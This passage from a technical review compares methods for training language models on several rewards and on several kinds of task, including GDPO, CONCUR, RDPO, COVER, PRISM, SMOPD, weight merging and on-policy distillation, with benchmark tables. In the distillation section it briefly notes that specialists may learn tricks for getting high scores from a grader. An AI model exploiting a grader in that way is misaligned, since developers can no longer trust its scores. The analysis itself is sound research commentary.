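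Normalising each reward separately can still magnify trivial differences, however. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight answers to a mathematics problem, with one reward for correctness and one for brevity. If all eight are correct and one scores 0.01 lower than the rest for brevity, that answer gets −2.47 before the batch step. If instead four are correct and brief and four are wrong and earn nothing, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer that is slightly longer than the others can therefore be penalised more than a wrong one.

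Secondary rewards can help one kind of task and hurt another. Leng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on equal shares of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each kind of task had a main reward and a secondary reward for length, and writing also had a reward model's score. The main reward already capped the secondary ones on answers that scored below one half. Removing the secondary rewards altogether raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3.

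Their method, CONCUR, adjusts the secondary scores within each group only as much as needed to keep them from contradicting the main reward. An answer with a higher main score can't receive a lower secondary score, and in the default version all answers with full marks on the main reward receive the same secondary score. On three models, the average over 15 benchmarks was more than four points higher with CONCUR than with GDPO. As Leng and colleagues acknowledge, CONCUR effectively gives the main standard strict priority within each group, so it would be the wrong choice for a developer who would accept slightly less correctness in exchange for much better text.

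### RDPO and LongCat-Flash

Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan trained their large model LongCat-Flash with RDPO (Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization), a more elaborate successor to GDPO. RDPO changes how each reward is normalised and corrects for rewards that overlap.

The first step aims to stop one unusual answer from dominating its group. RDPO sorts the group's scores on one reward and computes for each pair of neighbours

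gap = log(1 + difference / (c · σ))

where σ is a measure of how much that reward varies over the whole batch and c sets the strength of the compression. It divides the gaps by their total, spaces the answers between 0 and 1 in those proportions, and converts each position into the value of a normal distribution at that quantile. Suppose the scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and c · σ is 0.1. The last gap takes up 80% of the raw range but 61% after compression, so the best answer still stands out, though by less. RDPO divides by the group's own total, however, so an answer that trails seven equal ones by 0.01 gets the same value as one that trails them by 0.5. The problem of trivial differences therefore remains.

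The second step, *whitening*, adjusts for overlap between the scores. A rubric and a reward model may both score well-organised writing higher, so adding their scores would count that quality twice. For each kind of task, RDPO keeps a running estimate Σ of the covariances between the rewards. It multiplies each answer's vector of normalised scores A by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the rewards roughly uncorrelated, and then adds up the components.

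With only two rewards, whitening does less than its name suggests. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the vector (1, 1) is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue 1 + ρ, so the whitened scores add up to

(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ)

This is the ordinary sum divided by a constant, so it ranks the answers as before and changes only how much that kind of task counts in the batch. The task counts about 18% less at a correlation of 0.5 and 41% more at −0.5. Three of the four kinds of task in Meituan's mix had exactly two rewards.

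| Kind of task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct final answer, length |
| Programming | Correct behaviour of the program, length |
| Instruction following | Rule-based check of the instructions, rubric |
| General writing | Rubric, reward model, length |

Bai and colleagues also capped secondary rewards so they couldn't make up for a failure. An answer that misses an essential rubric item gets zero for the whole rubric, and if the rubric score is below 0.5, the reward model's score can't exceed the rubric score. Length rewards have a similar limit.

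The table shows some of the results for LongCat-Flash.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench (following guidelines) | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, creative prompts | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
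| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of the 14 measures that Bai and colleagues report, with the largest gains in writing and open-ended requests. But they did not train LongCat-Flash with GDPO, so their results don't separate the effect of RDPO's additions from the effect of normalising each reward separately.

They did make that comparison on a smaller model of the same family. RDPO scored 83.6 on IFEval, compared with 78.6 for GDPO, and did slightly better on five other benchmarks. On creative prompts, though, the score fell with each refinement of the method, from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. On LongCat-Flash, RDPO's second-largest gain over the starting point was on this same benchmark. Bai and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so it is hard to predict how RDPO would affect creative writing in a third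 model.

### When one score falls while the sum rises

Giving every reward equal influence does not ensure that every reward rises. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) studies training runs in which one objective declines while others improve. The paper counts a run as showing *cross-objective interference* if an objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective rises. This interference is between standards applied to the same answers, rather than between kinds of task.

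The main test rewarded small models for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems. It compared ten ways of combining these objectives, including five existing methods that combine rewards, four existing methods that combine gradients, and the paper's own new method. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that suffered every time. Whether interference occurred depended more on the model than on the method. Eighteen of the 19 runs used one of two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Qwen3-1.7B improved on all three objectives under eight of the ten methods.

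Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, because a model may lose accuracy during reinforcement learning even when accuracy is the only goal. It ended at 53.5% correct, compared with 35.9% when it trained on all three objectives with fixed weights, so most of the loss came from the other two objectives. The most extreme case was a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness score rose, since such short summaries have little room for error, but their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

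#### The covariance account

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a short calculation. In the formula for the optimal policy under a penalty for drifting, a small step η (which plays the part of 1/β) multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 + η(s − s̄), where s is the answer's combined score and s̄ the average. The average of any single reward r then changes by approximately

η · Cov(r, s)

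where the covariance is over the model's own answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward rises if the answers with high combined scores also tend to score well on it, and falls if they tend to score badly.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a long correct solution or a short wrong one. The correct solution scores 1 for accuracy, 0 for brevity and 0.4 for clarity, and the wrong one scores 0 for accuracy, 1 for brevity and 0.6 for clarity. If each score has a weight of 1, the sums are 1.4 for the correct solution and 1.6 for the wrong one. The covariance between accuracy and the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1.4 − 1.6) = −0.05, so training to raise the sum makes the wrong solution more likely. Raising the weight on accuracy above 1.2, with the other weights left at 1, would reverse this.

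The calculation is sound for one small step, but it explains only part of what Lu and Jiang observed. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts and, as the calculation predicts, did not improve. On the mathematics problems, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from a peak of 50% to 36%. Coverage in the summaries also collapsed, even though there were hardly any negative covariances.

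Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law describing a single update, and they offer a second analysis to explain the differences between models. It gives conditions under which training steadily raises the combined score towards its maximum. Progress can stall if, for example, the model rarely writes the best answer. That could explain why accuracy stops improving in some models, but it's less clear why it should then fall.

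#### COVER

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance gets too low. For each objective it keeps a running average c̄ of the covariance between the reward and the strength of the update that each answer receives. After every step it adjusts a number u by

u ← u + h · max(0, c* − c̄)

where c* is a target the developer chooses and h sets the speed. The objective's weight is exp(u). COVER never lowers u, and if every covariance reaches its target, the weights stop changing and training continues as an ordinary weighted sum.

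With the highest target tested, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, ending 10.1 points below its peak instead of 14.9. The brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. On a programming task, the pass rate dropped by 9.0 points instead of 14.1, and brevity again declined somewhat. COVER did not prevent the summaries from collapsing.

The mathematics result is still well below the 53.5% from training on accuracy alone. It's also unclear how much the covariance measurement contributes. At targets of 0.20 and above, the measured covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, up to 74% of the total. A schedule that raised the weight at the same pace without measuring covariance might do as well.

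### Combining policies instead of rewards

Another approach trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies afterwards. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, introduce a method of this kind called PRISM. It trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to write answers that fail on at least one of them. All of these policies share one network and differ only in a learned prefix that precedes the model's input. To write each token, PRISM computes

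z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores that the positive policies give to the possible next tokens, z₋ the scores from the negative policy, and the weights satisfy Σα − γ = 1. The user can change the weights after training. Only the positive policies update the shared network, so learning to write bad answers changes nothing but the negative policy's prefix.

In theory, PRISM is closer to mixing rewards than the paper's title suggests. Liang and colleagues derive it from an objective that adds up the weighted rewards and subtracts γψ, where ψ is high if any one reward is low. Without ψ, the ideal result is the same as for a weighted sum, but adding ψ can favour a balanced answer that no weighted sum would rank first. For example, the earlier monologues A, B and C scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If ψ is 1 minus the lower score, and accuracy and voice have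 equal weights, the objective favours C whenever γ is above 0.125. However, Liang and colleagues used a γ of only 0.05 when they tested different weights. Also, combining scores token by token matches the theory exactly only for single-token answers.

Experiments compared PRISM with GRPO on summed rewards, GRPO on multiplied rewards, and GDPO. In one test, models had to answer science questions correctly and in a required format. The overall score averages three percentages over two benchmarks: answers in the right format, correct answers, and answers that were both.

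| Model | Best of the other methods | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Liang and colleagues report 71.3 for the second model, but one of their averages doesn't match its components. Correcting it lowers the score to 65.9 and the gain from 8.0 points to 2.6. Most of the first model's large gain comes from putting more answers in the right format. On the harder benchmark, 81% of its answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 28% with the best alternative, while 33.0% were correct, compared with 30.8%. On a test of calling software tools, PRISM's accuracy was 53.5% and GDPO's was 52.1%. PRISM also runs the network once for each policy, so with three rewards every token takes about four times the computation.

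#### Specialists for each reward

In *SMOPD*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) address a problem that normalisation can't solve. If the model almost never gets the format right, nearly every group has identical format scores and so provides no signal for format, while a finer-grained accuracy reward provides a signal in almost every group. Their method first uses GDPO to train a teacher for each reward, giving that reward nine times the weight of the other (or 0.7 against 0.3 when the rewards are for helpfulness and harmlessness). A student then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the average of the two teachers' probabilities, while also applying a GDPO loss with equal weights. Training a student on its own answers to match its teachers is called on-policy distillation, and developers also use it to merge specialists in different kinds of task.

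On a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain over equal weights was large. The last two columns show results from separate tests of tool use.

| Method | Accuracy reward (−3 to 3) | Correct format | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.737 | 5.0% | 68.6% | 79.4% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| GDPO, weights 0.1 and 0.9 (the format teacher) | 1.771 | 97.5% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
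| SMOPD | 1.765 | 97.5% | 70.7% | 87.1% |

In the third row, changing the weights was enough to fix the format, without a second stage or any loss of accuracy. SMOPD's clear advantage over that teacher is on API-Bank. With a 3-billion-parameter model, all methods reached about 97% correct format, and plain GRPO had the highest total reward.

The case for merging is stronger when the rewards conflict. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 5.646, compared with 5.500 and 5.522 for its two teachers and 5.498 for GDPO. A closely matched run without the GDPO loss averaged 5.544, so imitating the teachers accounted for less than half of the improvement. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and scored these tests, so some of the gain may reflect their quirks.

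Training can also combine the gradients of separate rewards instead of the rewards themselves. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes one gradient for each of two rewards. If the gradients agree, it reduces the influence of the larger one. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, or, where one standard has priority, adjusts only the secondary standard's gradient. On average, it scored 0.415 points higher on helpfulness and 0.446 points higher on harmlessness than the best other method.

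### Which gains have other groups reproduced?

GDPO has had the most outside testing, because the groups that proposed rival methods used it as a baseline.

| Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues, four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B | 54.7 | 54.3 |
| The same, Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| The same, OLMo-3-7B | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| Fang and colleagues, helpfulness | 5.107 | 5.174 |
| Fang and colleagues, harmlessness | 6.411 | 6.435 |
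| Wang and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.607 | 5.598 |
| The same, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.425 | 5.498 |
| The same, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.461 | 5.583 |
| Liang and colleagues, tool calls in the right format | 64.4% | 93.8% |
| Liang and colleagues, correct tool calls | 51.3% | 52.1% |

GDPO does better in seven of the ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. Fang and colleagues trained each model three times, and the difference they found in harmlessness is smaller than the variation between runs. The only large gain is in the format of tool calls. Liang and colleagues describe GDPO's last step as a normalisation within each group, which would turn the −2 and +2 of the earlier example back into −1 and +1. If their code did the same, they tested a weaker version of the method. The arithmetic shows that GDPO corrects a real flaw, but correcting it doesn't reliably produce a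 better model.

The newer methods have less support. Among these studies, RDPO, COVER, PRISM and SMOPD are each tested only in the study that introduced them. Leng and colleagues came closest to testing RDPO independently, because they adopted Bai and colleagues' caps on secondary rewards, but they did not include RDPO among the seven methods they compared with their own.

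## Should kinds of task be trained together, in turn or apart?

Even if every grader applies the right standard, training on one kind of task can undo what the model learned from another. How much is lost depends partly on which of four common training arrangements developers use.

*Mixed training* draws each batch from several kinds of task or alternates between them. *Staged training* finishes with one kind before starting on the next, as in the Nemotron-Cascade models. *Weight merging* and *on-policy distillation* both begin with specialists, which are copies of the same starting model, each trained on a single kind of task. Merging then combines the specialists' parameters by arithmetic, while distillation uses the specialists as teachers for a single student model. *To Mix or To Merge* lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as examples of mixed training, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as models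 whose developers trained specialists first.

### How merging and distillation work

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the starting model and θ_d those of the specialist in task kind d. The simplest merge averages the specialists. *Task arithmetic* instead adds up their changes:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σ_d (θ_d − θ₀)

where λ is a number the developer chooses. Suppose there are five specialists and only the mathematics specialist changed a certain parameter. Averaging keeps a fifth of that change, but task arithmetic with λ = 1 keeps all of it. If two specialists moved the same parameter in opposite directions, their changes partly cancel. A method called TIES-Merging reduces this problem by dropping the smallest changes, choosing one direction for each parameter, and combining only the changes in that direction.

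On-policy distillation requires more training. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a version with several teachers. The student starts from the same model as the specialists did and writes an answer y to a prompt p. A program sends the answer to the specialist in that kind of task, which writes nothing itself but calculates the probability it would have given to each token. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher at each position in the answer. In the simpler of two implementations, the token y_t gets the advantage

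A_t = log π_d(y_t | p, y_<t) − log π(y_t | p, y_<t)

where π is the student, π_d is the teacher and y_<t is the answer up to that point. The update minimises

−(1/|y|) Σ_t A_t · log π(y_t | p, y_<t)

with A_t treated as a constant and limited to the range from −5 to 5. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage is log 0.2, or about −1.6, and the token becomes less likely. With the percentages reversed, the advantage is +1.6. When the two agree, it is zero.

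GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalises a whole proof for one false step. A teacher model can penalise only the tokens where it would have written something else. This stage doesn't use the graders, so the developer doesn't have to put proof and story scores on a common scale.

In an idealised case, distillation even has the same goal as reinforcement learning. If a teacher were exactly the optimal policy π* from the earlier formula, then

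KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z(p) − (1/β) · (E[r(p, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

Matching the teacher would therefore maximise the same reward with the same penalty. Real specialists don't reach that optimum, and the student also copies their flaws, including any tricks they learned for getting high scores from a grader.

### How much does later training undo?

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) give the clearest measurement of interference in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on coding, mathematics, factual questions and creative writing, in that order, with 5,120 examples of each. They scored programs with tests, mathematics and factual answers against an answer key, and stories by having a language model compare each one with a reference text. The table shows results on separate benchmarks after each stage.

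| Stage just finished | Coding | Mathematics | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.57 | 43.19 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Coding | 52.67 | 59.63 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Mathematics | 50.69 | 66.49 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Questions | 50.99 | 59.90 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Mathematics again | 51.05 | 66.04 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

The mathematics score fell by 8.83 points after the mathematics stage, while the scores for coding and questions held fairly steady. Three quarters of that loss, 6.59 points, came during the question stage rather than during training on creative writing, whose standard is furthest from that of mathematics. The question stage raised the score on questions by only 1.82 points. It did this damage to mathematics although both kinds of task were scored by the same rule, which gave 1 if the final answer matched the key and 0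 otherwise.

Two shorter sequences support this. When creative writing came directly after mathematics, the model scored 67.16 on mathematics, compared with 66.84 for a mathematics specialist. When questions came before mathematics, the model finished with 65.33 on mathematics and 63.00 on questions, within two points of both specialists. So the worst interference in this study was between two kinds of task with the same type of verifier, and it was mostly in one direction.

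The last row of the table shows that more training on mathematics reversed the loss, bringing the score back to 66.04 with little decline on other tasks. Ding and colleagues call this refresh short, but the checkpoint they selected came after 135 steps, compared with 180 for the original mathematics stage. Most of the recovery, however, came early in the refresh.

The refreshed model had the highest average over the four kinds of task, at 66.39, compared with 65.82 for refreshing all four kinds together and 65.62 for mixed training from the start. Ding and colleagues ran each arrangement once and warn against reading much into small differences. Mixed training reached 64.80 on mathematics, so it avoided most of the loss without any repair.

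A second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, showed the same pattern much more weakly. Question training lowered its mathematics score from 48.14 to 47.56, and 45 steps of mathematics training raised it to 48.76. A fall of 0.58 points in a single run could easily be noise.

### Where the damage lies

Ding and colleagues checked whether questions and mathematics pulled the parameters in opposite directions during their mixed run, which would be a natural explanation. The cosine between the two gradients stayed close to zero, meaning they were nearly orthogonal, although some parts of the network showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement. Mathematics did well in this run, so these gradients don't directly show what happened when it fell in the staged run.

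Gradients that are nearly orthogonal can still do harm. The formula from Yu and colleagues in an earlier section estimates the effect of one small step from the product of two gradients. For a whole stage of training that moves the parameters by δ, Ding and colleagues write the change in the mathematics loss as

g·δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

where g is the gradient of the mathematics loss before the stage and H̄ is a weighted average of the loss's curvature along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. After thorough training on mathematics, g is small, so the second term can dominate.

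Suppose the mathematics loss is 50a² + 0.5b² for two parameters a and b, and mathematics training has brought both to zero. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order estimate of any change in loss is also zero. But moving b by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005, while moving a by 0.1 raises it by 0.5, a hundred times as much. If later training ignores mathematics, nothing prevents it from changing a.

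To find the sensitive parameters, Ding and colleagues compared specialists in the four kinds of task with the original model. Between 77% and 89% of the parameters had barely changed. They then identified the tenth of neurons, the individual units inside each layer, that had changed most in each specialist. The overlap between any two specialists, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was below 0.19. The specialists therefore differed mostly in which neurons had changed, though the overlap was greater than the 0.05 or so expected by chance.

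Mathematics and questions used many of the same neurons, however. Among the most active tenth of neurons, the overlap between the two was 0.515, so about two thirds of each set were also in the other. The overlap between creative writing and every other kind of task was below 0.3. Training on questions could therefore make the model worse at mathematics by changing neurons it used for mathematics, even if training on mathematics had not changed them.

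The direction of the changes also seemed to matter. Where training on coding and training on mathematics both changed a neuron heavily, they tended to change it in the same direction, and training on coding also improved performance on mathematics. Training on questions and training on mathematics changed their shared neurons in opposing directions in some early layers and in similar directions in some middle layers.

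Ding and colleagues ran the most direct test, which was to undo part of the question training. They selected neurons that were active in both kinds of task, that had changed a lot during question training, and that had moved against the direction of mathematics training. They then reset these neurons to their values from before the question stage, with no further training.

| Parameters reset | Mathematics | Share of the loss recovered | Change on questions |
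|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.90 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Random neurons, 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Selected neurons, 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Selected neurons and attention units, 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
| All | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

The 9.8% reset recovered over half of the lost mathematics performance and gave up only 7% of the gain on questions, so the damage is evidently concentrated enough to repair selectively. All three criteria may not be needed to find it, since choosing neurons by activity alone also recovered 20.4% when the number chosen in each layer matched the full method.

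The evidence on curvature is weaker. Just after the mathematics stage, the loss curved 4.5 times as sharply in the direction of the 9.8% reset as in a random direction with the same number of units per layer. By the end of the question stage, the curvature in the reset direction was negative. The formula depends on the curvature along the whole path, which Ding and colleagues did not measure, so the second term remains a plausible explanation of the loss.

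### Studies that find little interference

*To Mix or To Merge* used a model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Base, and found almost no harm. The researchers first gave the model supervised training on 14 million examples, then trained it into separate specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and the use of software tools. On the other four kinds of task, no specialist scored more than 0.74 points below the common starting model, and most improved. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the mathematics specialist scored 58.46, higher than the science specialist's 53.79.

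The researchers also trained one model on all five kinds of task at once. It beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks but lost to the coding specialist on both coding tests. Training it took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the total for training five specialists and distilling them into one model. All five kinds of task had verifiable rewards, so the experiment didn't test training on stories or ordinary conversation.

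Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, combined a verifier for mathematics with a reward model for chat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on chat, on mathematics, or on alternating batches of both, always for 120 steps. The table shows the version that writes out its reasoning before answering. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench both test chat.

| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
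|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

Training on mathematics alone barely changed chat performance, and training on chat alone did not harm mathematics. The mixed run achieved 88% of the specialist's gain on both MATH-500 and WildBench, although it spent only half its steps on each kind of task. On AlpacaEval 2, it achieved only 41% of the specialist's gain.

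Another of Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on the obvious explanation for that shortfall, which is that the mixed run had less chat practice. Chat-only runs with 2,000 and 4,000 prompts scored 44.1 and 48.5 on AlpacaEval 2, well above the mixed run's 39.0. Mathematics training therefore probably interfered with whatever AlpacaEval 2 rewards, unless the smaller runs reused their prompts to fill the same number of steps. A mixed run with 240 steps would help settle the question.

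### Choosing an order for the stages

Developers who train in stages need a basis for choosing the order. Ding and colleagues took theirs from *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which sets the order by measuring *backward transfer*, the effect that training on one kind of task has on the score for another. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on a different kind of task, and tested each copy on all four kinds.

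| Test | Before training | After coding | After mathematics | After questions | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 29.6 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Mathematics | 55.5 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Questions | 41.5 | 40.1 | 37.9 | 51.3 | 42.0 |
| Writing | 74.2 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 63.0 | 78.3 |

Li and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training on a kind of task brings its score to the specialist's level whatever came before, and that each later stage changes that score by the same proportion as in the table. The best order is therefore the one in which later stages lower the earlier scores least. Question training cuts the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, so writing should come after questions. Mathematics training cuts the question score from 41.5 to 37.9, so questions should come after mathematics. Training on the other three doesn't lower the coding score, so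 coding can go first.

The resulting order is coding, mathematics, questions, then writing. The predicted changes in the logarithms of the scores add up to +0.07 for this order and −0.33 for its reverse, which Li and colleagues' method predicts to be the worst order.

Li and colleagues add a second reason for leaving writing until last. On every kind of task, training on mathematics and coding lowered the model's *entropy*, concentrating its probability on fewer possible next tokens. Training on creative writing raised entropy. They suspected that high entropy makes questions harder to learn, so they trained a model on questions while sampling its answers more randomly than usual. It scored 13.9, compared with 51.4 with ordinary sampling. A model trained on writing with much less random sampling improved from 78.3 to 82.5. These experiments imitate the effect of an earlier stage by changing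 how the model samples, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

In the recommended order, staged training averaged 58.1 over the four kinds of task, compared with 54.7 for mixed training and 51.6 for TIES-Merging. Much of the advantage over mixed training was in mathematics, and over half of the mathematics gain came from one small test, AMC23, where the staged model scored 70.0 and the mixed model 51.0. On writing, the staged model scored 84.2 and the mixed model 83.0, so mixing a judged task with verified ones did not noticeably hurt writing. The merged model scored 67.5 on writing, below the 74.2 the model scored before training. It may have inherited the question specialist's weakness at writing.

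### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring interference against different baselines. *To Mix or To Merge* and Bhaskar and colleagues trained on one kind of task and checked whether the score on another fell below the starting model's. Ding and colleagues checked whether later training removed earlier gains. By the first measure, Ding and colleagues' model shows hardly any interference either. Training on questions alone raised its mathematics score from 43.19 to 55.31. Question training lowered the score only when it came after the mathematics stage, from 66.49 to 59.90.

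This also undermines the assumption that a stage always has the same proportional effect. A developer who measured transfer only at the start on Ding and colleagues' model would have expected question training to improve mathematics performance by more than a quarter, but it reduced performance by a tenth. Developers who choose an order by Li and colleagues' method should therefore measure transfer again after each stage, at least for the tasks that have improved most.

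Keeping every kind of task in the mixture also helps. If an update for questions damages mathematics, the next mathematics prompts can repair it, whereas in a staged run the damage can accumulate for hundreds of steps. Compared with a specialist for each task, Ding and colleagues' mixed model scored 2.0 points lower in mathematics and 4.1 lower in coding, but 0.7 higher in writing. Both losses are much smaller than the 8.83 points that mathematics lost in staged training.

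Ding and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, as did the researchers whose small model became much worse at mathematics during chat training. A penalty might have preserved the model's skill at mathematics during the question stage, but it might also have slowed learning in every stage. Nobody has rerun their sequence with a penalty.

These results give little support to the idea that tasks interfere because their standards of success differ. Questions and mathematics shared a scoring rule but clashed more than writing and mathematics did. In Li and colleagues' table, an answer key or similar rule scored both questions and mathematics, yet training on questions hurt writing badly and training on mathematics didn't hurt it at all. The particular skills and the model's history seem to matter at least as much as the type of grader. But "mathematics" in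 these experiments means problems with a final answer to check. None of the experiments included written proofs or legal arguments, for which the standards of support differ most sharply.

### Does distillation combine specialists better?

Ma and colleagues compared all four arrangements on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They also tested ordinary supervised training on answers written by the specialists. All the methods started from the same model, and the score for each kind of task is

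(method's accuracy − starting accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy − starting accuracy)

The table gives the share of the gap closed, calculated from the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report. A score of 100% means that the combined model matches the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation (MOPD) | 91% | 95% | 95% | 93.7% |
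| Mixed training | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 85.7% |
| Training on specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82.4% |
| Staged training | 57% | 98% | 78% | 77.5% |
| Plain averaging of weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 32.8% |

MOPD finished 5.5 points ahead of mixed training, and its results were the most even across the three kinds of task. Staged training again did worst on mathematics, where accuracy fell during the software stage that followed. Instruction following was trained first and kept nearly all its gains, so the gains from the earliest stage aren't always the ones lost.

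The lead of 5.5 points exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because the scale magnifies differences where specialists improved little. MOPD's accuracy was about one point higher than mixed training's on average: 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. Ma and colleagues tested each model once on the 500 tasks in the software benchmark, so the 1.6-point difference is eight tasks.

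Distillation was also fast, with MOPD reaching roughly the specialists' level on instruction following after about 25,000 samples and on software after about 30,000. Mixed training needed at least 150,000 in each to come close. The MOPD figures exclude the specialists' own training, which took another 150,000 to 175,000 samples for each kind of task. MOPD therefore needs more training in total, but the specialists can be trained in parallel.

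Ma and colleagues argue that this separation is a major practical advantage. Each team can choose its own grader, training method and settings, and if one run fails, only that specialist has to start again. Xiaomi used MOPD to train MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, from specialists in mathematics, coding, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. The student scored higher than its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, but 2.2 points lower on one test of instruction following and 0.8 lower on one of software engineering. These results show that the method works at that scale, but not that it works better than the alternatives, because Ma and colleagues report no mixed or merged version of MiMo-V2-Flash.

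### Objections to distillation

MOPD needs a label for every training prompt, because the label determines which teacher scores the answer. Labelling is easy when the prompts come from separate collections of mathematics and software problems. It's much harder for the *Titanic* monologue, which needs both a historian and a storyteller. A developer could average the two teachers' probabilities, as SMOPD does for two rewards, but would then have to choose the weights. For "Tell me about the moon", the label would be a guess about what the user wants. Distillation moves the choice of standard from the grader to the router, but doesn't resolve the ambiguous cases.

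The results behind the 93.7% average are also uneven. The student closed only 64% of the gap on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where it scored 51.46 and its teacher 54.79. On AIME 2026, it beat the teacher by 1.66 points. Each competition has only thirty problems, so some of this variation is probably chance. Ma and colleagues then ran a second round, training new specialists from the student and distilling them again, which raised the average to 98.6%. That round covered only mathematics and instruction following, but it evidently did little damage to software accuracy, which went from 50.40 to 50.20.

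The method appears to need teachers that closely resemble the student. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.56, below the 54.48 it had before distillation. With the other implementation, which compares probabilities for the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell to 0.42. At the start, the outside teacher's divergence from the student was about 0.19 per token, nearly five times the specialist's 0.04. A developer therefore can't simply distil the best available model for each kind of task, because each specialist has to come from the student's own starting point.

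The most serious objection is that simpler methods may do nearly as well. *To Mix or To Merge* compared mixed training with several ways of combining its five specialists, based on their average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 61.57 |
| Mixed training | 61.18 |
| TIES-Merging | 61.00 |
| Training on specialists' answers | 60.53 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.22 |
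| Plain averaging of weights | 53.74 |

Distillation was only 0.57 points ahead of TIES-Merging, which needs no further training, and took an extra 1,452 GPU hours. The researchers suggest that developers still favour distillation because they can adjust the teachers' weights and the schedule along the way.

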